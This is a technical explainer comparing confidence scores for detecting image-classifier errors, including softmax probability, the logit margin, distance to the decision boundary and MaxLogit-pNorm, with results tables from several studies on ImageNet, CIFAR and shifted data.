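Cattelan and Silva found that in EfficientNet-B3, the classes ranked 100th and lower together contribute about twice as much to the softmax sum as the runner-up does. Most of the uncertainty in its MSP therefore comes from classes other than the runner-up, and a large part comes from some 900 very unlikely ones. With a temperature tuned for ranking, the contribution of these low-ranked classes falls to 0.005 times that of the runner-up. On this network, the margin has a NAURC of 0.181, against 0.255 for MSP.

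Fixing the calibration does not fix the ranking, so miscalibration is not the whole problem. Averaged over the classifiers, choosing the temperature by likelihood cut the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.131 to 0.030, but its average positive gain in NAURC was only 0.037. Choosing the temperature to minimise AURC gave a larger gain of 0.058, even though it left the calibration error at 0.104.

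For 26 of the 84 classifiers, Cattelan and Silva found that none of their methods made a worthwhile improvement. They argue that a network trained to give good probabilities should already have learned any simple rescaling of its logits that would help. But developers train many modern networks with methods chosen to raise accuracy, even if those methods make the probabilities worse.

### Label smoothing and mixup

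Label smoothing and mixup, the two methods that Cattelan and Silva suspect, are common in modern training. Cattelan and Silva cite a 2022 study by Fei Zhu and colleagues, which found that both methods make a classifier's errors harder to detect.

The reason label smoothing does this is not obvious. Suppose it takes 10% of the target probability from the right class and spreads it evenly over all 1,000 classes. A network that learned these targets perfectly would output 0.9 times the true probability of each class, plus 0.0001. An image with a higher true probability for its top class would still have a higher MSP, so smoothing would not change the ranking.

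Real networks don't learn their targets perfectly, and smoothing makes MSP much more sensitive to small errors in the low logits. Suppose one photograph certainly shows a cat, and a second has a 90% chance of showing a cat and a 10% chance of showing a lynx. With perfect learning, the smoothed network gives the first an MSP of 0.900 and the second 0.810. In the first photograph, each of the other 999 logits is 9.1 below the top one. If the network sets all of them 0.8 too high, the first photograph's MSP drops to 0.802, and it ranks below the second. Its margin falls only from 9.1 to 8.3, still far above the second photograph's 2.2.

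Without smoothing, the other 999 logits of the certain photograph could be much lower, for instance 15 below the top one. Raising them by 0.8 would then reduce its MSP only from 0.9997 to 0.9993, still well above the doubtful photograph's 0.9.

This example shows how label smoothing could produce the pattern that Cattelan and Silva found, but it doesn't prove that it did. It's less clear that mixup could produce it, because mixup splits the label for a blend of two images between two classes and leaves the targets for the other 998 at zero.

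Some evidence suggests that training matters more than a network's design. The four MNASNets share a design, and the two on which the margin wins are neither the two smallest nor the two largest. Results for ResNet-50 hint at the same thing. Cattelan and Silva tested a copy that was 81% accurate, and MSP had a NAURC of 0.321. Heng and Soh later tested a copy that was about 73% accurate, judging from their figures, and MSP had a NAURC of 0.248. The best evidence would come from training one network with and without label smoothing, keeping everything else the same. Cattelan and Silva used networks that other people had trained, and left the root causes to future research.

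### Tests on shifted data

Classifiers in use often receive images that differ from their training data. Liang, Peng and Sun argued in 2024 that a confidence score should be judged on all of a classifier's errors together, whether the input resembles the training data, belongs to an unknown class, or shows a known class in an unfamiliar form, such as a drawing of a cat. Earlier work had mostly studied these three kinds of error separately.

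They compare their two margin scores, with and without the division by class weights, with MSP, negative entropy and the score based on squared probabilities. Each comparison applies the scores to the same trained classifier. For uses such as medical diagnosis, where avoiding errors matters more than answering often, they also calculate AURC over only the most confident predictions. They conclude that the margins are more effective and reliable than the softmax scores across various tasks and classifiers.

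In 2025, Heng and Soh extended these tests to newer models. Following Liang, Peng and Sun, they mixed ordinary ImageNet images with images from a shifted collection, so that a score had to work on both at once. They tested EVA, a very large image classifier, and a version of CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. They also tested ResNet-50 to see whether the results depended on the huge data sets used to train the other two.

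The table shows the NAURC of both scores. ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs collected the same way as the original ImageNet, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. ImageNet-C contains photographs with artificial damage such as blur or noise, and the table uses its most severe level.

| Test images | CLIP: MSP | CLIP: margin | EVA: MSP | EVA: margin | ResNet-50: MSP | ResNet-50: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
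| ImageNet only | 0.542 | 0.246 | 0.256 | 0.161 | 0.248 | 0.201 |
| With ImageNetV2 | 0.521 | 0.250 | 0.266 | 0.168 | 0.257 | 0.207 |
| With ImageNet-Sketch | 0.524 | 0.234 | 0.319 | 0.197 | 0.196 | 0.225 |
| With ImageNet-C | 0.328 | 0.226 | 0.215 | 0.163 | 0.203 | 0.193 |

The logit margin beats softmax confidence in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is ResNet-50 on sketches, where the margin loses by 0.029, although it wins by 0.047 with the same classifier on ordinary photographs. The better score for a classifier can therefore depend on the images.

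The margin also beat MSP when the shifted images came from classes the model didn't know, so every answer was wrong. This held for both models Heng and Soh tested, on all four collections of such images. For EVA, the average NAURC was 0.189 with the margin and 0.260 with MSP. Two scores based on how close an image's features are to those of the training images did slightly better, at 0.186.

### Why the CLIP result may be too favourable

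CLIP shows by far the largest gains in the table, but part of the difference probably comes from how Heng and Soh calculated MSP. CLIP gives each class a similarity between −1 and 1, and normally multiplies it by a learned factor of about 100 before the softmax. Heng and Soh describe their logits as the plain similarities and don't mention the factor.

The factor greatly affects MSP. Suppose an image's similarity is 0.30 to the best description, 0.25 to the next and 0.15 to each of the other 998. Its MSP is 0.993 with a factor of 100 but only 0.00116 without it, barely above the 0.001 it would have if all the similarities were equal. Leaving out the factor is the same as multiplying the temperature by 100, and at very high temperatures MSP ranks images by the top logit minus the mean logit.

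Heng and Soh's results fit this explanation. For CLIP on ImageNet, MSP and the max logit have the same NAURC, 0.542, as expected if MSP is close to its high-temperature limit and the mean similarity varies little between images. For EVA, their NAURCs are far apart, at 0.256 and 0.371.

If the factor was missing, the CLIP columns compare the margin with badly scaled MSP, and they don't show how much the margin would gain over MSP with the usual scaling. The results for EVA and ResNet-50 don't have this problem, so they are better evidence. The EVA results also extend Cattelan and Silva's finding to a larger and more recent classifier. Averaged over the four EVA rows, the margin reduces NAURC from 0.264 to 0.172.

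Even where the margin beats softmax confidence, combining it with other information about the image can improve error detection. Heng and Soh mainly proposed checking whether an image's features are closer to those of training images the classifier got right or to those it got wrong. Adding this comparison to the margin reduced the average NAURC from 0.172 to 0.157 for EVA and from 0.207 to 0.195 for ResNet-50. Unlike the margin alone, the combined score needs labelled training images and a search or calculation over their features.

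### Text classification

The margin did slightly worse than MSP in Heng and Soh's one test on text. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews. On reviews like those in the training data, MSP had a NAURC of 0.368 and the margin 0.376. On the shifted reviews, MSP had 0.401 and the margin 0.410.

A small difference is expected with only five possible ratings. The two scores can rank a pair of predictions differently only if the predictions' margins differ by less than ln 4, or about 1.4, compared with 6.9 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. There also aren't hundreds of irrelevant classes whose probabilities could add up. The third-ranked class is often plausible, because a lukewarm review might have three, four or even two stars. MSP depends on that class's logit and the margin doesn't, which may be why MSP did better here. This result comes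 from one model on one data set, so it can't establish how the scores compare on text in general, especially for tasks with many more classes.

### When both scores fail

A different approach is to change an image slightly and see whether the prediction changes. Kalita and Singh tested this in 2026 with slight rotations, blur, added noise and three other changes. Their score combined how often the predicted class stayed the same with how little its probability changed.

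On clean images, the method did worse than MSP in every model family. For convolutional networks in which only the last layer was trained, its AUROC was 0.057 lower on average, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Among images with similar logit margins, the size of the logit shift caused by the changes predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. Kalita and Singh recommend either MSP or the margin for clean data.

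The small changes did help on noisy versions of CIFAR-10 images, where they revealed errors that the margin missed. They helped more when models were more overconfident, whereas the margin helps with underconfidence. If noise gives the wrong class a large lead over all other classes, both MSP and the margin will be high. The benefit did not extend to kinds of image damage absent from the data used to fit the method, so the method isn't a general replacement for either score.

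### Checking a particular classifier

No published result can be used to predict which score will work better on a particular classifier. The margin is more likely to help if the classifier has many classes, was trained with a modern method, or rarely produces an MSP close to 1. With two classes, the margin and MSP rank predictions identically, so there is no need to compare them.

With more classes, comparing the two scores takes little computation, since one pass through the network on labelled examples it hasn't trained on gives the logits for both. One then calculates AURC or AUROC for each, depending on which kinds of error matter most in the planned use, with MSP computed in 64-bit precision so that rounding doesn't put it at a disadvantage. With a thousand or more labelled examples, MSP with a tuned temperature is worth including as a third candidate, provided that the examples used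 for tuning are kept out of the comparison.

The number of errors in the set limits how small a difference the check can detect. With 500 images, including 100 errors, an AUROC of around 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, which is about as large as the difference between MSP and the margin on VGG16. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this suggests, because both scores rank the same images. Repeatedly resampling the images with replacement and recalculating the difference each time shows how much it varies. If the margin doesn't win clearly, it makes sense to keep MSP.

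The labelled examples also need to resemble the inputs the classifier will receive in use. For Heng and Soh's ResNet-50, the margin would have looked better in a check on ordinary photographs, but MSP was the better score once sketches were included.

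## Logit gaps as distances to the decision boundary

The logit margin counts a lead of 2 over "dog" the same as a lead of 2 over "truck", even though erasing one lead might take a much smaller change in the features than erasing the other. Dividing each gap by the fastest rate at which it can shrink as the features change gives the distance the features would have to move before the two classes tied.

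The cat picture from the start has features (3, 0, 1) and logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck. Subtracting the dog weights from the cat weights gives (0.5, −1, 0.5). The gap shrinks fastest when the features move in exactly the opposite direction to this vector, and each unit of movement then reduces it by the vector's length, 1.22. Cat and dog therefore tie after 2/1.22 = 1.63 units, at features of (2.33, 1.33, 0.33), where both logits are 2.67. For any predicted class i and rival j,

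distance to the boundary = (logit of i − logit of j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖

where w_i and w_j are the weight vectors of the two classes and ‖ ‖ means ordinary length. This norm depends only on the last layer's weights, which are the same for every input. Feature norm scores and logit p-normalisation use norms that change from one input to the next.

The formula finds the nearest point where two classes tie, but a third class may have a higher logit there. It puts the cat–truck tie 3/1.41 = 2.12 units away. At that point cat and truck both have a logit of 2.5, but dog has 2.75, so the network would predict "dog". The region where the network predicts "truck" starts 2.16 units away. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2023) proves that the formula never overstates the distance to another class's region and is exact for the nearest one. Computing it added no measurable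 time to the 0.53 milliseconds that the paper's CIFAR-10 classifier needs per image, while finding the distance by repeated search took almost a second.

If all the weight vectors are equally far apart, every logit gap is divided by the same number. The logit margin alone then ranks inputs by distance to the nearest boundary, as Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. Networks trained long after they fit their training data tend towards this equal spacing, a pattern known as neural collapse, but don't quite reach it in practice.

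### How unequal weights change the ranking

Liang, Peng and Sun instead compute a geometric margin by dividing each class's logit by the length of that class's weight vector, then subtracting the second-largest result from the largest. In the small network, the lengths are 1.41 for cat and truck and 1.22 for dog, so the cat picture has a geometric margin of 4/1.41 − 2/1.22 = 1.20. The table compares the cat picture with two other inputs to the same network.

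| Features | Prediction | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Logit margin | Geometric margin | Distance to nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 1) | cat | 4, 2, 1 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.63 |
| (3, 0.5, 1) | cat | 4, 2.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 1.22 |
| (2, 4, 0) | dog | 2, 5, 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.41 |

Each score ranks the pictures differently. The dog picture has the smallest logit margin, but the dog and truck weights are only 0.71 apart, so its lead of 1 over truck puts it 1.41 from the boundary. The second cat picture has a larger lead over dog, 1.5, but is only 1.22 from the boundary.

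With more than two classes, the geometric margin is not the distance to a decision boundary. Dividing a logit by the length of its weight vector gives the distance to the plane where that logit is zero, and the prediction doesn't change at that plane. (A two-class support vector machine has only one plane, which is the decision boundary.) If the cat picture's dog logit rose to 4, equal to its cat logit, the picture would be on the decision boundary, but the geometric margin would be 0.44 in favour of dog. Liang, Peng and Sun note that the division can change the order of the classes. When it changes which class comes first, the score measures the lead of a class that the network did not predict.

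When all the weight vectors have the same length, the geometric margin and the logit margin rank inputs identically. The distance to the nearest boundary can still rank them differently, because it also depends on the angles between the weight vectors.

### Why the nearest boundary is not the whole story

Liang, Peng and Sun argue that a score should reject inputs near the boundaries first, since a small shift in the data could push those inputs across. They illustrate this with their artificial problem of four round clouds of points, where all the weight vectors have length 1. When each score rejects a fifth of the points, the margin removes those along the boundaries. MSP mostly removes points near the centre, where all four classes meet, and accepts some that lie almost exactly on a boundary. The margin still did better than MSP after the researchers moved every point at random by up to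 0.5 in each direction, but with moves of up to 2 it was no longer better at high coverage.

However, the margin depends only on the nearest boundary and ignores a second one close by. In the original clouds, a point that is 0.1 from both of its boundaries has a 52% chance of belonging to the predicted class, while a point that is 0.08 from one boundary and 1 from the other has a 68% chance. The margin ranks the first point higher, although its predicted class is more likely to be wrong. MSP includes both rival classes, and at the right temperature it would rank the two points correctly.

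### fDBD: averaging the distances

fDBD, the detector that Liu and Qin built on their formula, uses the distances to all the other classes. It was designed for OOD detection, specifically for images of unknown classes. For the cat picture, the distances are 1.63 to dog and 2.12 to truck, with an average of 1.88. The method then divides this average by how far the features are from the mean of all training features. If that mean were (1, 1, 1), the cat picture would be 2.24 away from it and would score 1.88/2.24 = 0.84.

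Liu and Qin added the division because the average distance grows as features move away from the training mean, for known and unknown classes alike. Without it, an unknown image with features far from the mean could score as high as a known image with features closer to the mean. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, fDBD, which has no settings to tune, separated known from unknown images with an average AUROC of 0.942 over four collections, compared with 0.901 for MSP.

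Averaging the distances and dividing by the features' distance from the training mean could both hurt error detection. With 1,000 classes, the nearest boundary supplies only one of the 999 distances in the average, so a nearby boundary barely lowers the score. If the weight vectors are equally far apart, the average is LogitGap divided by a constant, so it gives the ranking that MSP approaches at very high temperatures. The division removes much of the information in the size of the features. If all the logits are equal at the training mean, doubling the features' displacement from it doubles both the average distance and the divisor, which leaves the score unchanged.

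In 2026, Shin and Kim tested fDBD on classifier errors as one of 19 methods they compared with their own. The table gives the average AUROC under shift. For CIFAR-100, the shifted images have 15 kinds of artificial damage at five levels of severity. The ImageNet tests use the same kinds of damage, plus a set of unusually hard photographs and a set of paintings and other renditions.

| Training data | Network | MSP | fDBD |
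|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.787 | 0.800 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.815 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.830 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.811 |

fDBD was the best of all the published methods on both CIFAR-100 networks, but it usually lost to MSP on ImageNet. Across five ImageNet networks and 77 test conditions each, it matched or beat MSP's AUROC in only 40 of the 385 cases, and in the worst case it was 0.066 lower. The averaging may be part of the reason, since ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100. But Shin and Kim did not test fDBD's steps separately or include the logit margin, so their results can't show how distance to the nearest boundary would have done.

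### From features to pixels

Distance in feature space measures how far the features would have to move, but not how much the image would have to change to move them. The input-space margin is the smallest change to the pixels that changes the prediction, usually measured by the largest change to any one pixel. There is no practical way to calculate it exactly for a deep network, so researchers estimate it with a slow search for the closest image that gets a different prediction.

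Ngnawé and colleagues asked when the logit margin can replace this search. They call a network margin-consistent if its logit margin and its input-space margin rank all inputs in the same order. They proved that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for any size of pixel change, some cutoff on the logit margin perfectly separates the predictions that such a change can flip from those it can't. This follows almost directly from the definition, so it is more informative to ask how close real networks come to being margin-consistent.

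The researchers tested 32 networks, 19 trained on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. All had gone through adversarial training, which exposes a network to slightly altered images that are likely to fool it, so that small changes affect it less. For each network, they estimated the input-space margin of 10,000 test images and used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the images' order by this margin with their order by logit margin. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. A correlation of 0.8 means that, apart from ties, 90% of image pairs are in the same order.

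The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.82 for 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks and between 0.74 and 0.85 for all the CIFAR-100 networks. On these 30 networks, the logit margin detected predictions that a change of 8/255 per pixel (about 3% of the pixel range) could flip, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. The other two CIFAR-10 networks had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43 and AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.83. Both were trained with methods designed to widen the input-space margin directly, though that may be a coincidence.

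Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency appears when the layers before the last one stretch distances by about the same factor for every image. An upper limit on this factor isn't enough, because the factor could be near the limit for one image and far below it for another. For the two exceptions, they trained a small extra network to predict the input-space margin from the features, which raised the AUROCs to 0.88 and 0.94. The features therefore contained information about fragility that the logit margin didn't capture.

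These results may not carry over to ordinary networks, where tiny changes to an input can flip nearly every prediction and inputs differ little in their distance to the decision boundary.

### A fragile prediction can be correct

Ngnawé and colleagues distinguish detecting fragile predictions from detecting errors, since an input close to a decision boundary can be on the correct or the wrong side of it. One of their CIFAR-10 networks classifies 81.9% of test images correctly, but only 36.9% are both classified correctly and robust to a change of 8/255. The network is therefore correct but fragile on 45% of images and wrong on 18%. Even if every wrong prediction were fragile, about 71% of the fragile predictions would be correct, so rejecting all of them would discard far more correct answers than errors.

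Distance can still help flag errors if wrong predictions tend to be closer to the boundary than correct ones. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) found this pattern in three kinds of image classifier and used an estimate of the input-space margin as the confidence score.

They estimate it in two ways. Both first find a direction in which changing the pixels weakens the current prediction. The slower method then tries different distances along that direction until it finds where the prediction changes. The faster one takes a single tiny step, measures how much each logit changes, and assumes that the logits continue in straight lines. For each rival whose gap is closing, it calculates

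estimated distance = logit gap / rate at which the gap closes

and keeps the smallest value. This has the same form as the distance in feature space. The difference is that the divisor now depends on the image, whereas the distance between two classes' weights is the same for every image.

Yan and Weng also propose Radius Aware Training (RAT), which is meant to push correct predictions away from the boundary while leaving wrong ones close to it. RAT adds a slightly altered copy of each training image, which is harder to classify if the network classified the original correctly and easier if it didn't. The AUROCs below are for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, using the slower estimate.

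| Training | MSP | Input-space margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.898 | 0.926 |
| RAT | 0.937 | 0.959 |

The score and the training each helped. On the RAT network, the faster estimate reached 0.957. It processed 825 images a second, compared with 60 for the slower estimate and 952 for MSP. Yan and Weng's version of MSP appears to include a gradient calculation, so plain MSP would be faster.

The advantage did not extend to ImageNet. On a ResNet-50 trained with RAT, the input-space margin had an AUROC of 0.847, lower than the 0.868 for MSP. MSP had 0.864 on an ordinarily trained copy, so RAT barely changed its AUROC. The version of Yan and Weng's method that did best on ImageNet was RAT with MSP, although they say that their method beats all the other confidence scores on every data set.

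The comparison also leaves out the logit margin. The CIFAR-10 network is over 97% accurate, and at that accuracy rounding can lower the measured AUROC of MSP. Tuning the temperature of MSP and making a small change to the input raised that AUROC from 0.898 to 0.913 without RAT. Some of the remaining gain might therefore come from using raw logits, which doesn't require measuring distance in pixels.

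Making all predictions more robust does not necessarily make errors easier to detect. When Yan and Weng gave a ResNet-18 ordinary adversarial training, the median input-space margin rose from 0.00089 to 0.0033 for correct predictions and from 0.00017 to 0.00049 for wrong ones. The AUROC stayed about the same, at 0.825 compared with 0.829. They conclude that training has to treat correct and wrong predictions differently. Their WideResNet test only weakly supports this, because ordinary adversarial training reached 0.955 and RAT reached 0.959, a difference within the variation between runs.

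### What small changes add to the logits

An image-specific divisor improves on the logit margin only if it helps separate correct predictions from wrong ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh examined a similar question for mild image changes such as rotation and blur, and proved that a change can flip a prediction only if it moves the logits by at least the margin divided by √2. For example, the smallest shift that erases a margin of 2 lowers the top logit by 1 and raises the runner-up by 1, which moves the logits a distance of 1.41.

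Whether a prediction flips therefore depends on its margin, which is available without making any changes, and on how its logits move. Kalita and Singh show that if these movements are unrelated to correctness among inputs with the same logits, checking for flips can't improve on the best score calculated from the logits alone. Their results on clean images were close to this. They didn't test movement in the worst possible direction, so RAT's divisor could still be informative.

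Kalita and Singh used the link between margins and flips to set a cutoff on the margin. They measured how far the six mild changes moved the logits of a set of unlabelled images, then chose the cutoff so that the chance of an image passing it and then flipping is at most 5%. On average, 23% of test images passed, and 98.9% of those were correctly classified, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The share that passed ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, another set of small photographs. The 5% guarantee covers flips under those six changes, not classification errors, and it holds only if new images resemble the ones used to set the cutoff.

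Extra passes through the network can help more when the predictions are averaged. On 14 CIFAR-10 networks, averaging over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.921 for the margin and 0.920 for MSP. Checking whether the prediction changes does help on noisy images, where a score based on blurring alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on that noise.

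### Adversaries can inflate the margin

Someone who can optimise the input can raise a wrong class's logit far above all the others, which makes both the margin and MSP large. Distances calculated from the logits and the last layer's weights can be manipulated in the same way. Kalita and Singh altered images slightly to fool 14 networks, then tested whether confidence scores could tell the altered images from clean ones. With changes of at most 2/255 per pixel, MSP had an AUROC of 0.37, worse than chance. At 8/255 the AUROC fell to 0.023, so altered images almost always had higher confidence than clean ones.

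Ngnawé and colleagues estimated input-space margins by searching for the closest altered image with a different prediction. The images they found had small logit margins, but this search finds images just past the decision boundary. An adversary can move an image further past the boundary, where its logit margin may be larger.

Kalita and Singh's consistency score detected the altered images better than MSP or the margin in every run, with an AUROC of 0.83 at 2/255. An adversary who also tries to keep the prediction stable can defeat the score. In their test on four networks, the strongest such attack pushed the score's AUROC below 0.1, but the share of attacks that changed the prediction also fell, from at least 98% to less than 10%.

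## Dividing the logits by their p-norm

RAT estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing each logit gap by a number specific to the image, which takes extra computation to find. Logit p-normalisation also uses a different divisor for each input, but calculates it directly from the logits as their p-norm. Cattelan and Silva proposed it to fix classifiers on which MSP ranks errors badly. Their main version, MaxLogit-pNorm, uses the largest normalised logit as the confidence score and had the highest average gain in their study of 84 ImageNet classifiers.

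### The calculation

MaxLogit-pNorm first subtracts the mean logit from every logit, a step known as centring. It then calculates the p-norm of the centred logits and divides the largest of them by it:

score = (largest logit − mean logit) / (sum over all classes of |logit − mean logit|^p)^(1/p)

The cat picture has logits of 4, 2 and 1, with a mean of 2.33, so the centred logits are 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33. With p = 2, their norm is √(2.78 + 0.11 + 1.78) = 2.16, and the score is 1.67/2.16 = 0.77. With p = 4, the norm is 1.82 and the score is 0.92. Scores with different p are on different scales, so all inputs need the same p. Centring and dividing don't change the order of the classes, so the prediction stays the same.

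The division removes all information about the overall size of the centred logits. If the features of the cat picture doubled from (3, 0, 1) to (6, 0, 2), the logits would double to 8, 4 and 2, but the MaxLogit-pNorm score would still be 0.77. A feature norm score would double, and a larger norm is taken as evidence that the prediction is right.

### Working from probabilities alone

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax outputs unchanged, so the usual training loss doesn't determine the mean logit. The shift does change the normalised score, however, unless the logits are centred first. With p = 2, dividing the cat picture's largest logit by the norm of the uncentred logits gives 0.87. If all three logits were 10 higher, the result would be 0.65.

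Centring also allows the score to be calculated from the softmax probabilities when the logits are unavailable, because the logarithm of a class's probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every class. For the cat picture, the log probabilities are −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17, each 4.17 below the corresponding logit. Subtracting their mean gives 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33 again.

This helps when a company's classifier returns only probabilities, but the probabilities need to be precise. A service that rounds to three decimal places would report zero for most of 1,000 classes, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Rounding the top probability to 1 does little harm, because the small probabilities still differ between inputs.

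### How the score resembles softmax

Let r be the size of a class's centred logit, ignoring its sign, divided by the largest centred logit. The score then satisfies

1/score^p − 1 = sum over the other classes of r^p

This has the same form as the equation for MSP. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that softmax raises e to the power of each logit, while p-normalisation raises each logit to the power p. Because r^p equals e^(−p × ln(1/r)), MaxLogit-pNorm gives the same ranking as MSP would at a temperature of 1/p if ln(1/r) replaced each logit gap. It therefore compares logits by their ratios instead of the differences that MSP uses.

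A larger p gives less weight to classes with small centred logits. Suppose the largest centred logit is 1, one rival's is 0.9, and 900 other classes have 0.1 each. With p = 2, the close rival adds 0.81 to the sum and the 900 others add 9. With p = 4, the close rival adds 0.66 and the others only 0.09. At p = 6, the others add less than 0.001, so the score depends almost entirely on the close rival.

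With 1,000 classes, most centred logits are usually much smaller than the largest. The method then works much like the margin, which is unaffected by distant classes. With p = 2, input A, which has a top logit of 5 and 999 others at 0, scores 0.9995. Input B, with logits of 5, 4 and 998 at −10, scores 0.73. MaxLogit-pNorm therefore ranks A above B, as the margin does, whereas MSP at T = 1 ranks B above A.

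### Why it can beat temperature scaling

P-normalisation in effect gives each input its own temperature, whereas temperature scaling uses one for all inputs. When a rival logit is close to the top one, r^p is approximately e^(−p × gap/a), where a is the largest centred logit. This is the rival's term in MSP at a temperature of a/p. With p = 5, the effective temperature is 2 for an image whose largest centred logit is 10, and 4 for one whose largest is 20.

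Suppose the top two centred logits are 10 and 8 for one image and 20 and 18 for another, and all other classes are negligible. Both margins are 2, so neither the margin nor MSP at any temperature can separate the images. MaxLogit-pNorm ranks the first image higher because its second-largest logit is 80% of its largest, compared with 90% for the other image.

That order is better if the network produced larger logits for the second image without having more evidence. If the larger logits do reflect more evidence, dividing by their p-norm discards useful information. We can't tell from the formula which is true of a given network, and a single temperature may be the better choice for some networks.

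### A problem with few classes

MaxLogit-pNorm gives no information when there are only two classes. After centring, the two logits are always equal in size and opposite in sign, such as 1 and −1, or 5 and −5, so every input gets the same score. That score is 0.71 with p = 2 and a different constant with another p. The method is therefore useless for a chest X-ray system that gives a separate yes or no for each finding, but MSP and the margin still work as usual.

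With three classes, the score can fall when a competing class becomes less likely, because the norm ignores signs. In the cat picture, truck has the lowest logit, but its centred logit of −1.33 is four times the size of dog's, so truck lowers the score more. If the truck logit fell from 1 to −2, "cat" would be more likely to be correct and MSP would rise from 0.84 to 0.88, but MaxLogit-pNorm with p = 2 would fall from 0.77 to 0.62.

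This matters less when there are many classes and the top logit is much farther from the mean than the lowest logit is. Xia and colleagues found that the larger positive logits dominated the score in practice. Good results on ImageNet are still weak evidence that the score works for a classifier with three or four classes.

### Results on ImageNet

Cattelan and Silva normalised the logits before calculating several scores, including MSP and the logit margin. The table gives NAURC on the same two networks as before, with p chosen on the 5,000 tuning images. The last column gives the average positive gain over plain MSP, where higher is better.

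| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL: raw | EfficientNet-V2-XL: normalised | VGG16: raw | VGG16: normalised | Average positive gain when normalised, 84 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.173 | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.068 |
| Softmax margin | 0.382 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.189 | 0.066 |
| Max logit | 0.77 | 0.169 | 0.338 | 0.202 | 0.069 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.173 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.062 |

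On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the max logit is the worst of the four raw scores but the best after normalisation, when its NAURC of 0.169 is 62% lower than that of plain MSP. The other normalised scores come close, so most of the benefit comes from the normalisation rather than the choice of score. MaxLogit-pNorm has the practical advantage of needing only one setting, p, because the scale of the logits no longer affects it. Normalised MSP also needs a temperature because MSP depends on the scale of its inputs.

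On VGG16, normalisation also improves the max logit greatly, from 0.338 to 0.202, but plain MSP is still better at 0.184.

MaxLogit-pNorm brought a worthwhile gain on 58 of the 84 classifiers. Its average positive gain was 0.069, only moderately higher than the 0.058 for MSP with a tuned temperature and the 0.055 for the raw margin. Either alternative provides most of that average benefit, although individual networks may differ.

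### Falling back to MSP

Cattelan and Silva add a fallback for networks like VGG16. After choosing the best p on the tuning images, the user compares the normalised score with MSP and keeps MSP if normalising brings no significant gain. The average positive gain already assumes such a fallback.

The fallback has the same limits as any comparison on labelled images, and searching over many values of p makes MaxLogit-pNorm more likely to look better by chance.

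### Accuracy after tuning

With plain MSP, a more accurate classifier such as EfficientNet-V2-XL can be worse for selective classification than a less accurate one. After Cattelan and Silva applied MaxLogit-pNorm with the fallback, the 84 classifiers ranked in almost the same order by accuracy as by AURC.

Some of this agreement was inevitable because AURC depends partly on accuracy. But the classifiers' NAURCs also became much more similar, and coverage at a 2% error rate followed accuracy closely, which makes the finding more convincing. A developer who plans to use this method can therefore choose among ImageNet classifiers mostly by accuracy and worry less about how well MSP ranks each one's errors.

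The classifiers did not all become equally good at ranking their own errors. More accurate ones still tended to have a lower NAURC.

### Shifted images and other data sets

A value of p that works on clean images could fail on damaged ones. To test this, Cattelan and Silva chose p on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied it unchanged to the newer photographs in ImageNetV2 and to ImageNet-C, which has 15 kinds of artificial damage.

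The table shows how many shifted images a ResNet-50 could classify, abstaining on the rest, while keeping the 80.84% accuracy it has on the original images. Each ImageNet-C row is an average over the 15 types of corruption.

| Test images | Accuracy if it answers everything | Coverage with MSP | Coverage with MSP, tuned temperature | Coverage with MaxLogit-pNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
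| ImageNet-C, level 1 | 67.8% | 72.1% | 73.0% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet-C, level 2 | 58.9% | 52.3% | 55.9% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet-C, level 3 | 49.8% | 37.4% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet-C, level 4 | 37.9% | 19.3% | 24.7% | 27.0% |
| ImageNet-C, level 5 | 26.5% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 14.5% |

MaxLogit-pNorm has the highest coverage in every row. At the most severe level, it accepts 70% more images than MSP but must still reject over 85% of all images. On ImageNetV2, normalisation adds 2.4 percentage points, while tuning the temperature doesn't help.

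These figures probably overstate what a typical user would gain. MSP does badly on this copy of ResNet-50 even on clean images, with a NAURC of 0.321, leaving plenty of room for improvement. The coverage figures also depend on a threshold that keeps accuracy at 80.84% on the shifted images. Setting it exactly would require labels for those images, and a threshold set on clean images could let through more errors.

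Across all the classifiers, gains on ImageNetV2 were similar to those on ImageNet. Every network had a worse NAURC on ImageNetV2, but the values on the two test sets had a correlation of 0.983. Cattelan and Silva attribute the decline to the drop in accuracy, since less accurate networks also have worse NAURC on ImageNet. Six networks tested on ImageNet-C, from the old AlexNet to the recent ConvNeXt-Large, followed the same pattern.

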